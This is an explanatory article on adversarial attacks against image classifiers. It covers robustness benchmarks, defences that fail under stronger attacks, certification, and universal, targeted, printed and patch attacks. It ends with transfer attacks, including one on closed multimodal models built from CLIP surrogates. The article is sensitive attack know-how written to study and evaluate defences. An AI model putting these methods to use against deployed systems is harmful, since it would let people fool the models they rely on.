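Most papers report a robust network's accuracy on clean images without that of an ordinary network, which makes it hard to see how much accuracy was lost. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Compared with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same design, the robust ones lost an average of 8.5 percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, all under L-infinity limits. The ImageNet results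 ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

These averages mix old and new models. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those of 2019 to 77.4% for those of 2024. However, Bunzel took the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe although improved versions exist, so a team that would otherwise use the best available recipe would probably lose more accuracy than the averages suggest.

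Robust networks are also less confident. According to Salvatore and colleagues, they typically give the right class 60% to 70% confidence on CIFAR-10 pictures that they label correctly, while standard networks often give it 95% or more. Networks that resist small, exact changes can also be less resistant to other kinds. Croce and colleagues found that a standard network correctly labelled 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures under heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption in that test collection.

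An attack can reduce accuracy more in some classes than in others. In the linear model, the attack reduces every margin by 3.54, so it changes the label of a picture with a margin of 3 but not one with a margin of 8. A class that resembles another class will have many small margins. On CIFAR-10, cats are the obvious class to check, because the dataset also has a dog class. The leaderboard gives only one average for all ten classes, so it doesn't show whether cats do worse. An average of 73.7% could mean 73.7% in every class, or 78% in nine classes and 35% for cats.

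The check requires the robust accuracy for the 1,000 test cats alone and a confusion matrix showing which labels the attacked pictures received. It also requires the clean accuracy for cats before and after adversarial training, because the training may have made the network worse at classifying unaltered cat pictures too. CIFAR-10 has no fish class, so this test can show whether cats are being misclassified as dogs or frogs, but not as fish.

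### The best results in 2026

The table below shows four entries from the April 2026 RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, which allowed L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy to which any attack had reduced each model.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
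| First PGD-trained network (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

The WideResNet, a large convolutional network also trained on 300 million generated pictures, holds first place. MeanSparse adds a step that blocks small deviations of a feature from its average. This seemed to improve accuracy by more than 1.5 points, but accuracy fell to 73.10% when the attackers replaced that step with a smooth approximation while computing gradients. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack for their largest vision transformer. That would be the highest figure if it held up, but they measured it themselves and the leaderboard doesn't list it.

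On ImageNet, with the smaller limit of 4/255, the top model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison is a transformer with MeanSparse, which classifies 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The second number may be a little high, given what happened to MeanSparse on CIFAR-10. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, so these records have stood for some time. An attacker who has the weights can still make the best CIFAR-10 network misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right, with a change few people would notice.

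### How defences came to look stronger than they were

Many published defences have scored well against the attacks in their own papers and badly against later ones. The leaderboard lists a method from ICCV 2019 at 0.28% accuracy under attack and one from ICLR 2020 at 0.26%, each with a clean accuracy near 90%. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples, although they still exist. The network with its logits multiplied by 100 is a crude example. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient differs on every run, or insert an operation whose output jumps or stays constant as its input changes.

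For this reason, Croce and colleagues admit only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't run an optimisation loop while classifying. The rules help, but they don't catch everything. One entry keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output change abruptly. It scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after many more restarts of the gradient-free part. A different network with the same mechanism fell to 0.16% under an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for a specific defence.

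Newer proposals sometimes anticipate this problem. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the last layer's weighted sums with distances to a typical feature vector for each class, and computes part of those vectors from the network's own predictions. Wang warns that this involves discontinuous jumps and that a naive gradient attack would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore tests the defence with attacks built on several smoother substitute networks and then transferred to it. This is good practice, though other researchers usually try harder than a defence's inventor to break it.

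An outside test can greatly change how robust a defence appears, as happened with *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan. The defence makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise and feeds them to the network together. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their answers with a rule called CrossMax, on the theory that an attack that fools one layer won't fool them all.

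As a toy example of CrossMax, suppose an attack has fooled the third of three layers, so that the layers give cat and fish the logits (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 9). The plain averages are 3 for cat and 4 for fish, so fish wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's scores, which gives (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−9, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are 0. Finally, it takes one of the next-highest scores for each class. With the second-highest, cat has 0 and fish has −2, so cat wins. (The released code takes the third-highest.) The output depends on only a few of the layers' scores, and the gradient contains no information about the rest.

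The two authors claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They also showed that changing a blank image to raise its score for "cat" produces cat-like shapes, as it does with adversarially trained networks. This impressed people in the field because it suggested that the gradients were informative and that nothing was masking them.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the official code and first tested the attack used in the original evaluation. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack found it only 60% of the time. The attack's failure to find an adversarial example therefore cannot show that none exists.

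They then improved the attack piece by piece, with the following results on 100 test pictures from each dataset:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that uses a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
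| More steps, more draws and the Carlini-Wagner loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack, picture by picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax while building the attack, then applying the resulting image changes to the complete defence. If CrossMax had been a real source of robustness, changes built without it should have failed against it. Every technique in the table already existed. The test used only 100 pictures, so the final figures could be off by several points, but that is small compared with the fall from 62% to 11%. The result covers only the released version. The highest claimed robustness came from larger models, some with adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues could not test these because the code and weights were not public.

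Fort found a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation. The attack ran in several stages and measured the limit at each stage from the previous stage's output, so the total change could grow to ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack saves the finished pictures to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and runs the pictures through the original defence. The cat-like shapes were real, but the defence was still weak. Many robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people, but a network can have such gradients without being robust.

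### A guarantee by randomised smoothing

All of the figures so far depend on the best attack anyone has tried. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit alters the label. One RobustBench entry, a small network trained for provable robustness, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. This training lowered its clean accuracy to only 44.73%.

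Randomised smoothing gives certificates for large networks too. It uses the network as a voter. To classify a picture, one makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The network has to train on noisy pictures for this to work at all. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the network would say "cat" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

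R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can take away cat's majority. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved this bound in 2019.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The true share p could be lower than 99% because of sampling error, but a standard calculation shows with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 97.6%. That lower bound corresponds to 1.98 standard deviations, so R = 0.5 × 1.98 = 0.99.

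Changing the picture by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. In the proof's worst case, a flat boundary separates the images the network labels "cat" from those it labels "fish", and δ moves the copies straight toward it. The share of copies labeled "cat" then falls from Φ(1.98) to Φ(1.98 − ‖δ‖/0.5). A change of size 0.5 therefore leaves that share at Φ(0.98), or 84%, at the least. The guaranteed share falls to 50% when the change reaches size 0.99.

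The guarantee is firm but covers only small changes. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, an L2 size of 0.99 is about 0.65 of a brightness level per value, so it doesn't cover the 3-level change in the linear example, whose L2 size is 4.6. On a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the same L2 size is about 4.6 levels per value. More noise would give a larger radius for the same share of votes, but σ = 0.5 is already 128 brightness levels, and the network has to recognise the cat through it. Each label also takes 1,000 runs of the network. The certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so if a smoothed network calls a cat a fish, "fish" can still be certified.

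### Robust networks and human categories

Like adversarial training, a certificate covers only images close to particular pictures. Farther away, robust networks can still disagree with people, as in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues. The four networks they compared had robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, so they included some of the strongest available. The team found its pictures by searching the inputs of an image generator. The search used only the networks' outputs, so gradient masking can't explain the results.

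The networks often disagreed with people even on unambiguous pictures. When all ten viewers of a picture gave the same answer, each network agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, and again no network did much better than the others. On pictures designed to make two other networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Part of the mismatch is therefore specific to the network the search targeted, but part remains when the search targets other networks. All of the networks had been trained against L-infinity changes of 4/255. The eight classes in the experiment included lion and golden retriever but no domestic cat or fish.

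## Making one change work on a whole class, on printed objects and on other models

The attacks described so far fit a change to one picture, give the network the exact altered pixel values, and use that network's own weights. An attacker may instead want one change that makes the network call any picture of a cat a fish, a change that still works after printing and photographing, or one that fools a network whose weights are secret. The attacker can use much the same method for all three, fitting the change to many pictures, views or networks at once by following the average of their gradients.

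### One change for many pictures

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many pictures. In the linear model of the previous section, the weights are the same for every picture, so a change that takes 3.54 off one cat's margin takes about 3.54 off every cat's margin, and the model calls every cat with a smaller margin than that a fish. In a deep network, the gradient differs from picture to picture, so the attacker has to find one direction that works for many pictures.

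Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published the first universal perturbations in 2017. Their method starts with no change and goes through a set of training pictures. Whenever the current change fails to flip a picture's label, the method adds the smallest extra change that does, then cuts the total back to the permitted size. With a limit of 4% of the size of the pictures, the result changed the labels of roughly 80% or more of them, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The attacker can compute the change in advance and then only has to add it to each picture.

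Those perturbations were untargeted. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, combined the same procedure with the fast gradient sign method to make a model assign pictures to one chosen class, using changes they describe as almost imperceptible. Such a change can make the model label cats as fish, but it also makes the model label dogs and lorries as fish.

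### From one class to one other class

Turning only the cats into fish is harder. Suppose a change adds a fixed amount to each logit, as it does in a linear model. The numbers below are invented.

| Picture | Change | Cat logit | Dog logit | Fish logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | None | 5 | 3 | 1 | Cat |
| Dog | None | 3 | 5 | 1 | Dog |
| Cat | Fish +5 | 5 | 3 | 6 | Fish |
| Dog | Fish +5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | Fish |
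| Cat | Fish +5, dog +2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Fish |
| Dog | Fish +5, dog +2 | 3 | 7 | 6 | Dog |

Raising only the fish logit makes the model classify both the cat and the dog as fish. Raising the dog logit a little as well keeps the dog classified as a dog, but the winning class then leads by only 1 in both pictures. The logits for real cats and dogs vary around these values, so the model will still not classify some cats as fish, and it will misclassify some dogs as fish.

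Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built an attack around this conflict. It is "double targeted" because the attacker chooses both the source class and the target class, which they call the sink class. The loss has one part for pictures of the source class and another for pictures of all other classes:

L = L(source) + α · L(others)

Benz and colleagues set the weight α to 1. For a picture of a cat that the network labels correctly, the first part is

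L(source) = max(cat logit − highest other logit, 0) + max(highest non-fish logit − fish logit, −D)

The first term falls to zero once cat no longer has the highest logit. The second is the targeted Carlini-Wagner loss, where D is the lead that fish's logit must reach. If the logits are 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for fish, the first term is 1 and the second is 3. If the change moves the logits to 3, 4 and 6, the first term is 0. The second would be −2, but with D set to 1 it cannot fall below −1.

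For pictures of other classes, the loss is the ordinary training loss, computed as if the network's label before the change were correct. So if the network originally labelled a picture "dog", the loss rises when the change lowers the probability of "dog".

Clamping the loss terms at floors of 0 and −D keeps the source class from dominating the optimization. Without the floors, the loss could keep falling as the fish logit rose on cats already classified as fish, and the resulting change would also convert more dogs. A single picture with very steep slopes could also dominate the average gradient. With the floors, a cat picture classified as fish by a lead of D adds nothing to the gradient, so the remaining pictures determine the next step.

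The search starts with a change of zero and runs for 500 steps. Each step draws a new batch of pictures, half from the source class and half from the others. It then averages the gradients, updates the change and rescales it to the limit of 15 brightness levels (15/255) per pixel value. The batches are balanced because one ImageNet class makes up about a thousandth of the pictures, so a random batch of 100 would usually contain none from the source class.

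*CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, tested balanced batches in an attack on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by 48.8 percentage points on the five classes and 17.3 on the rest with balanced batches, but by only 8.0 and 1.8 with ordinary random batches. Giving pictures from the five classes 19 times the weight in random batches worked almost as well as balancing, so the benefit comes mostly from restoring the influence of the source class.

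### How often it works, and on what else

Benz and colleagues drew ten pairs of ImageNet classes at random, such as wig to lab coat and photocopier to castle, and attacked four convolutional networks. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) had earlier attacked the same four designs with the same limit but ten other pairs. Their method also uses pictures from inside and outside the source class, but it balances the two groups by rescaling their gradients and doesn't clamp the logits. The table gives averages over ten pairs. "Source" is the share of source-class pictures that received the target label, and "others" is the share of pictures from all other classes that received it.

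| Network | Benz and colleagues: source | Benz and colleagues: others | Akhtar and colleagues: source | Akhtar and colleagues: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2% | 17.6% | 80.6% | 29.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 31.1% |
| Inception-V3 | 73.2% | 13.7% | 71.0% | 24.1% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 77.2% | 17.2% | 86.4% | 37.1% |

The later attack converted about half as many pictures of other classes, and usually somewhat fewer of the source class too. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different pairs of classes. In the Benz experiments, the source rate for a single pair ranged from 58% to 96%, with each rate measured on only 50 validation pictures.

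Benz and colleagues present the attack as hard to notice because it mostly spares the other classes. On ImageNet this is doubtful. For ResNet-50, the change gave the target label to 73.4% of source pictures and 16.7% of other pictures. In the validation set, which has 50 source pictures and 49,950 others, that would be about 37 source pictures and more than 8,300 others, or over 200 others for each source picture. An attacker who can choose which pictures to alter doesn't need a selective change. Selectivity matters when the change affects everything the network sees, as a film on the camera lens would, and a rate of 17% would be conspicuous there.

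The attack was far more selective on German traffic signs. On one network it converted 86.7% of the source signs and 1.2% of the others. Benz and colleagues suggest this is because pictures of the same type of sign differ so little. Akhtar and colleagues found something similar when they switched identities in a face-recognition network, with 81.6% success on the source person and 1.9% on other people. They suspect that having the face fill most of each picture helps. Cats appear in many poses and surroundings, so results for them would probably be closer to those for ImageNet than to those for traffic signs.

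Benz and colleagues also tested the attack with parts of the loss removed. On four ImageNet pairs, the full loss converted 80.5% of source pictures and 17.9% of others. Without the part that protects other classes, the figures were 98.0% and 74.5%, so a change built only on cats to make the model call them fish would also make it call most other pictures fish. When they kept only that part and the term that removes the original class from first place, the attack converted nothing. Raising the weight α can reduce the effect on other classes. For one pair, doubling it lowered the source rate from 94% to 90% and the rate for others from 21.4% to 9.0%, but the attack stopped working at a weight of 10.

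A change that turns one class into another may not work in reverse. Akhtar and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the change and measured how large it had to be to convert 95% of a class's training pictures. Turning airships into school buses took an average L2 size of about 3,930 (in brightness levels), while turning school buses into airships took about 6,590.

### Attacks with no chosen target

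The earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues is also aimed at a chosen group of classes, but it counts any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, with a limit of 15 levels, it cut ResNet-50's accuracy on three classes of shark from 83.3% to 16.6%, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.1% to 60.0%. Mistaking one species of shark for another counts as an error, so the drop doesn't show that the network stopped recognising sharks as fish.

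Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, dispensed with training pictures and repeated steps. They removed the nonlinear steps from a copy of the network and replaced each operation that takes a maximum with one that takes an average. What remains is a linear model with one list of pixel weights per class. The change for cats then follows from a formula:

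δ = ε · sign(average weights of all other classes − cat weights)

The computation takes seconds. At a limit of 10 levels, the change altered the labels of 34% to 51% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the network, compared with 8% to 10% for random changes. The attacker has to know the true class of each picture to choose the right change. Replacing the average with the fish weights would aim the change at fish, although the success rate would probably be lower for a single target.

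Gupta and colleagues measured how much each simplification lowers an attack's success rate. On VGG-16, an attack fitted to each picture succeeded 99.4% of the time. Using the average of the other classes instead of the nearest one reduced this only to 96.2%, while removing the nonlinear steps reduced it to 46.0%. This last rate varied widely by class, with the change succeeding on fewer than 20% of pictures in 77 classes and on more than 80% in 37. The rate for each class on ResNet-18 differed from that on VGG-16 by an average of only 11 percentage points, so some classes seem to be easier to attack whatever the network.

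### Printed pictures

Printing a picture and photographing the print changes its pixel values by more than many attacks do. The process shifts the colours, blurs the edges and adds noise, and the camera is never perfectly straight. An adversarial change that depends on exact pixel values might well disappear.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether attacks still worked on photographs of printed pictures, using attacks that weren't designed to allow for the camera. They printed attacked and unaltered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and without fixing the angle or distance. A program used square codes in the corners of each page to find and crop the pictures, and an Inception network then classified the crops.

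They compared a single gradient-sign step with two attacks that take many small steps. One moves the picture away from the correct class, and the other moves it towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. The table shows the share of pictures labelled correctly, as a range across four sizes of change.

| Attack | Attacked files | Photographs of attacked prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
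|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.4–36.3% | 36.4–54.5% | 65.7–79.8% |
| Many steps, away from the correct class | 12.7–28.4% | 48.0–62.6% | 63.7–72.9% |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 0.0–20.6% | 60.0–75.8% | 71.1–76.8% |

The attack that was most effective on the image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. In one setting, the least-likely-class attack cut accuracy on the files to 1%, but the network still labelled 60% of the photographs correctly. The single-step attack kept much more of its effect, probably because it changes every pixel value by the full amount and depends less on precise coordination between those changes. The overall pattern is clear, although small differences mean little because each percentage comes from about 100 pictures.

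These pictures were chosen at random, but an attacker can pick better ones. In a second test, Kurakin and colleagues used only pictures that the network had labelled confidently and whose digital versions the attack had already made it mislabel. In the best setting for the one-step attack, the network labelled 5.1% of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with 81.8% of the unaltered ones. Both tests measured only how many labels were correct, so they don't show how often a photograph kept the wrong label an attacker had chosen.

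### Averaging over views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made the camera part of the calculation. Their method, Expectation Over Transformation, starts from a list of things that may happen to the picture, such as rotation, rescaling, noise or a change of brightness. At every step the attacker draws some of these at random, applies them to the altered picture, and computes the gradient through each of them. The aim is the change δ that maximises

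average over transformations t of log P(fish | t(x + δ))

within a limit on how different the picture may look. The logarithm matters. Suppose a cat has a margin of 3 both upright and tilted. One change takes 8 off the margin when the picture is upright and nothing when it is tilted. Another takes 3.5 off in both positions. The first lowers the average margin more, but the tilted picture is still a cat. With the second, fish has a probability of 62% in both positions. The average logarithm is −1.53 for the first change and −0.47 for the second, so the method prefers the one that works in both views. Like clamping in the class-to-class attack, the logarithm leaves little to gain from cases that are already won.

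In a well-known demonstration, this group altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that a network labelled it "guacamole". With an ordinary targeted change, rotating the photograph slightly brought back the cat label, but the label stayed "guacamole" when the change had been averaged over rotations.

For solid objects, the attacker alters the surface texture of a three-dimensional model. Rendering software turns the texture into a picture from a random viewpoint, with random lighting and background, and back-propagation carries the gradient from the label through the rendering to the texture. Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle with such a texture, and the network classified it as a rifle from many viewpoints. Their photo caption describes the turtle as altered to be classified as a rifle from every viewpoint, while the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says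 more cautiously that this happens in most cases. An unaltered turtle got the right label nearly 100% of the time.

Averaging isn't always necessary. Akhtar and colleagues didn't adapt their class-to-class change to the camera, but reported that it still worked when they held colour prints of the altered pictures in front of a live webcam. Without adapting the change to the camera, though, an attacker can't control which views will work.

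### Patches

In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a printed sticker that anyone can see. They let pixel values change by any amount, but only within a small area. The attacker optimises the patch over many pictures and over random positions, sizes and rotations, so it doesn't have to match a particular scene. In the best-known example, a sticker beside a banana made a network label the picture "toaster".

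Like the paper tag with the word "fish" on it, a patch is too large a change for the usual definition of an adversarial example. Unlike the tag, it gets its pattern from optimisation and need not contain anything a person can read. (Researchers also use patches as a tool for studying what a network responds to.)

Benz and colleagues tried to make patches selective. They restricted their class-to-class change to a circle, allowed any pixel value inside it, and attacked VGG-16:

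| Source and target | Source pictures converted | Other pictures converted |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer to hummingbird | 80.0% | 42.7% |
| Screwdriver to go-kart | 92.0% | 44.9% |
| Coffee mug to chocolate sauce | 96.0% | 41.6% |

The patches converted the source class at least as reliably as the faint full-picture changes did, but they also converted more than 40% of images from other classes. Benz and colleagues show photographs in which a patch changes the label of the source object but not that of another object. At these rates, it would be easy to find another object whose label the patch also changed.

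### Building the change on another network

When the target model's weights are secret, the attacker can build the change on a substitute network, usually called a surrogate, and then submit the altered picture to the target. The competing explanations of adversarial examples differ on why this works. Success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

Gupta and colleagues applied each network's class-wise changes to the four others. Changes built on VGG-F, an older and smaller network, altered 51.7% of VGG-F's labels but only 15.6% of ResNet-50's, not far above the effect of random changes. Changes built on ResNet-50 altered more of VGG-16's labels (48.1%) than of ResNet-50's own (33.8%).

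Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance when they attacked three classes of aircraft. Changes built on ResNet-152 lowered accuracy on those classes by 54.7 percentage points on VGG-16, while changes built on VGG-16 lowered it by only 0.7 points on ResNet-152. The exact sizes are uncertain because the table uses the surrogate's clean accuracy, rather than the attacked network's, as the starting point in every row. Correcting for this could raise the smallest drops by up to 8 points and lower the largest by a similar amount, but the imbalance would remain large. One failed transfer may therefore be due more to the surrogate than to the security of the network under attack.

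An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will work can use several at once. This ensemble attack lowers the average loss over all the surrogates, just as Athalye and colleagues average over views. A change that exploits a peculiarity of one network lowers the average loss only a little, so the search favours changes that work on most of them. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks this way to make the pictures they showed to people. To estimate how well a change will transfer, the attacker can keep one network out of the ensemble and test the change on it.

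### Why a chosen label transfers less often

On the second network, an untargeted attack only needs the correct class to lose first place, while a targeted attack needs one particular class to win it. Suppose the second network gives a picture of a tabby these logits before and after the change:

| | Tabby | Egyptian cat | Tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| After | 4 | 4.5 | 2 |

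The change lowered the tabby logit and raised the tench logit, as the attacker intended, but not enough for tench to win. The class that was already close behind tabby ranked first instead. This is usually counted as a successful untargeted transfer, although the network still classifies the image as a cat.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues measured how common such near misses are in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021). They took 19,025 validation pictures that seven networks, including two vision transformers, all labelled correctly. They used PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack to alter the pictures against one network at a time, then tested the results on the others. This produced 289,244 adversarial images that changed the label on another network. They set the PGD limit at 38 brightness levels, which is large enough to see, because they wanted many successful transfers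 to study.

For 71.1% of these images, the label they received was already among the attacked network's top five for the original picture. The correct class ranked first, so only four wrong classes could count. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly across the other 999 classes, the share would have been 0.4%.

Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's hierarchy to see whether the new label stayed in the same broad group:

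| Group of the original picture | Classes in the group | Adversarial images | New label in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felines | 13 | 3,895 | 51.3% |
| Aquatic vertebrates | 16 | 5,355 | 44.5% |
| Birds | 59 | 22,402 | 71.4% |
| Canines | 130 | 53,294 | 84.6% |

A new label is more likely to stay within a large group by chance, since a dog can be mislabeled as any of 129 other canine classes. A feline has only 12 other feline classes, which would receive 1.2% of the new labels if these were spread evenly, far below the 51.3% observed. About half of the "successful" attacks on felines made a network confuse one kind of cat with another. The rest could have been labeled as dogs, household objects or anything else, so at most 48.7% were labeled as fish, and probably far fewer.

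A high transfer rate on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could make an unknown network call a cat a fish. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether making a model confuse two brown dog breeds should count as an adversarial success. It should if the system has to identify breeds, but the share of cats labeled as fish is a more useful measure of whether an attack can turn cats into fish.

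### Closed models that answer in words

Many commercial models describe pictures in text, and outsiders have no access to their weights or logits. An attacker can use openly available CLIP models as surrogates, changing the cat picture until, on average across several of them, its vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a fish photograph. The change only has to shift the commercial model's internal representation in a similar way, so that model doesn't need a class called "fish".

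Success is harder to count here than in an ordinary classifier. If the model answers "a cat lying beside a fish", the attack has added the target without removing the source. A strict rule would require the answer to name a fish and no cat, while a lenient one would accept any mention of a fish. Some tests might use another language model to judge how closely the answer matches a description of the target picture, and the result depends on the threshold for a match. The same answers can give very different success rates under these rules. The company may also resize or compress pictures before the model receives them, and can replace the model at any time, so a measured rate applies only to the version tested on that date.

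## Why small changes are enough: the competing explanations

Researchers know how to compute a small change that makes a network label a cat as a fish, but they disagree about why a small change is enough. An early guess was overfitting, meaning that the network fits its training pictures but behaves erratically on everything else. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that this is unconvincing because a change built on one network often fools another, while accidental quirks should differ from network to network. Researchers now variously attribute the effect to the network's nearly linear response, faint cues in the training pictures, the number of pixels, the way layers store features, or the size of the regions that networks assign to each class.

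### A nearly linear response

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to small changes. In a linear model, the effects of thousands of tiny changes add up, which is how a change of 3 brightness levels per value could reduce the margin by 3.54 in the earlier example. Designers build networks largely from linear steps to make them easy to train, but on this account those steps also make them easy to attack.

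If so, a single gradient step should usually succeed. In tests on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each value by a quarter of the full brightness range. One step made a simple linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the digits and a deeper network 89.4%. (A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.)

As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the linear explanation fits less well with the fact that attacks that take many steps work better than single-step attacks. Extra steps would not help against an exactly linear network, so the network's response must be nonlinear within the range of a typical attack.

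A more basic problem is that linear classifiers need not be fragile. If you enlarge a picture by replacing each pixel with four copies, and divide each weight by four, the margin stays the same, and a 3-level change can reduce it by only as much as before. A large number of inputs therefore doesn't by itself make a linear model easy to fool. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that the fragility comes from the angle of the decision boundary, which can tilt until it passes very close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary.

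A toy case with two features shows the effect. Fur is 1 in cats and −1 in fish. A faint texture is close to 0 in all photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. One classifier scores photographs by fur alone, with the boundary at 0, so an attacker has to change fur by 1 to reach it. Another uses the same boundary but adds 25 times the texture to the score. It labels almost all the same photographs correctly, because the texture term rarely exceeds 0.75 in either direction, but lowering the texture by slightly more than 0.04 changes the label from cat to fish. Both classifiers are linear, so although linearity explains how small contributions add up, it doesn't explain why training would produce the fragile one.

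### Faint cues that predict the class

One possible explanation is that networks use faint texture to classify images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many patterns that people don't notice but that predict the class. Training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't push a network toward the cues that people use. A small change to a photograph of a cat can reverse these faint patterns while the cat still looks the same to people.

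Their main experiment tested whether attacks add real information about the target class. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, such as a cat, and altered it slightly until a network gave it another label, such as "deer". They stored the altered picture with that label and repeated this for the whole training set. To a person, almost every label in the new set looks wrong. They then trained a fresh network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the changes were meaningless noise, the fresh network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy.

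The fresh network labelled about 63% of the ordinary test pictures correctly when target classes were chosen at random, and about 44% when a fixed rule moved each class to the next one. Training on the original pictures gives about 95%. The 44% is more striking because, under the fixed rule, every training picture that showed a cat was labelled "deer", so a network that had learned from the visible shapes would have called all the test cats deer. The fresh network must have learned much of what it knew from the faint changes.

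Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with a counterexample. He searched for changes that fooled one network but not others, then repeated the training experiment with them. This time the new network didn't learn to classify ordinary photographs. The changes carried no usable information about the target class, so they were bugs. Nakkiran also constructed an artificial task in which all the useful cues were robust, and ordinary training on noisy labels still produced a fragile network. Standard attacks often contain real cues, as the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows, but an attack can work without them.

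In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues also questioned how much information these cues carry about the objects. They tested the cues on networks that learn without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The fragile cues were of little use there, while robust features transferred better. The texture that a classifier uses to identify deer may therefore be a shortcut for classification rather than general information about deer.

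### The number of pixels

Another account starts from the space of all possible pictures. With 150,528 values between 0 and 1, this space is a cube with 150,528 dimensions. In such a cube, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the volume. The share of points farther than an L2 distance ε from the region is at most

e^(−πε²)

A change of one brightness level per value has an L2 size of 1.52, for which the formula gives 0.07%. If "cat" fills less than half of the cube, everything else fills more than half, so a one-level change would be enough to move almost any point out of the cat region.

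Ali Shafahi and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem in 2019. If a class is spread evenly enough over the cube, most of its pictures have an adversarial example nearby, whatever the classifier. But photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube, since nearly all of its points look like television static. The theorem includes a factor that grows as the class becomes more concentrated, and if that factor is large enough, the theorem guarantees nothing.

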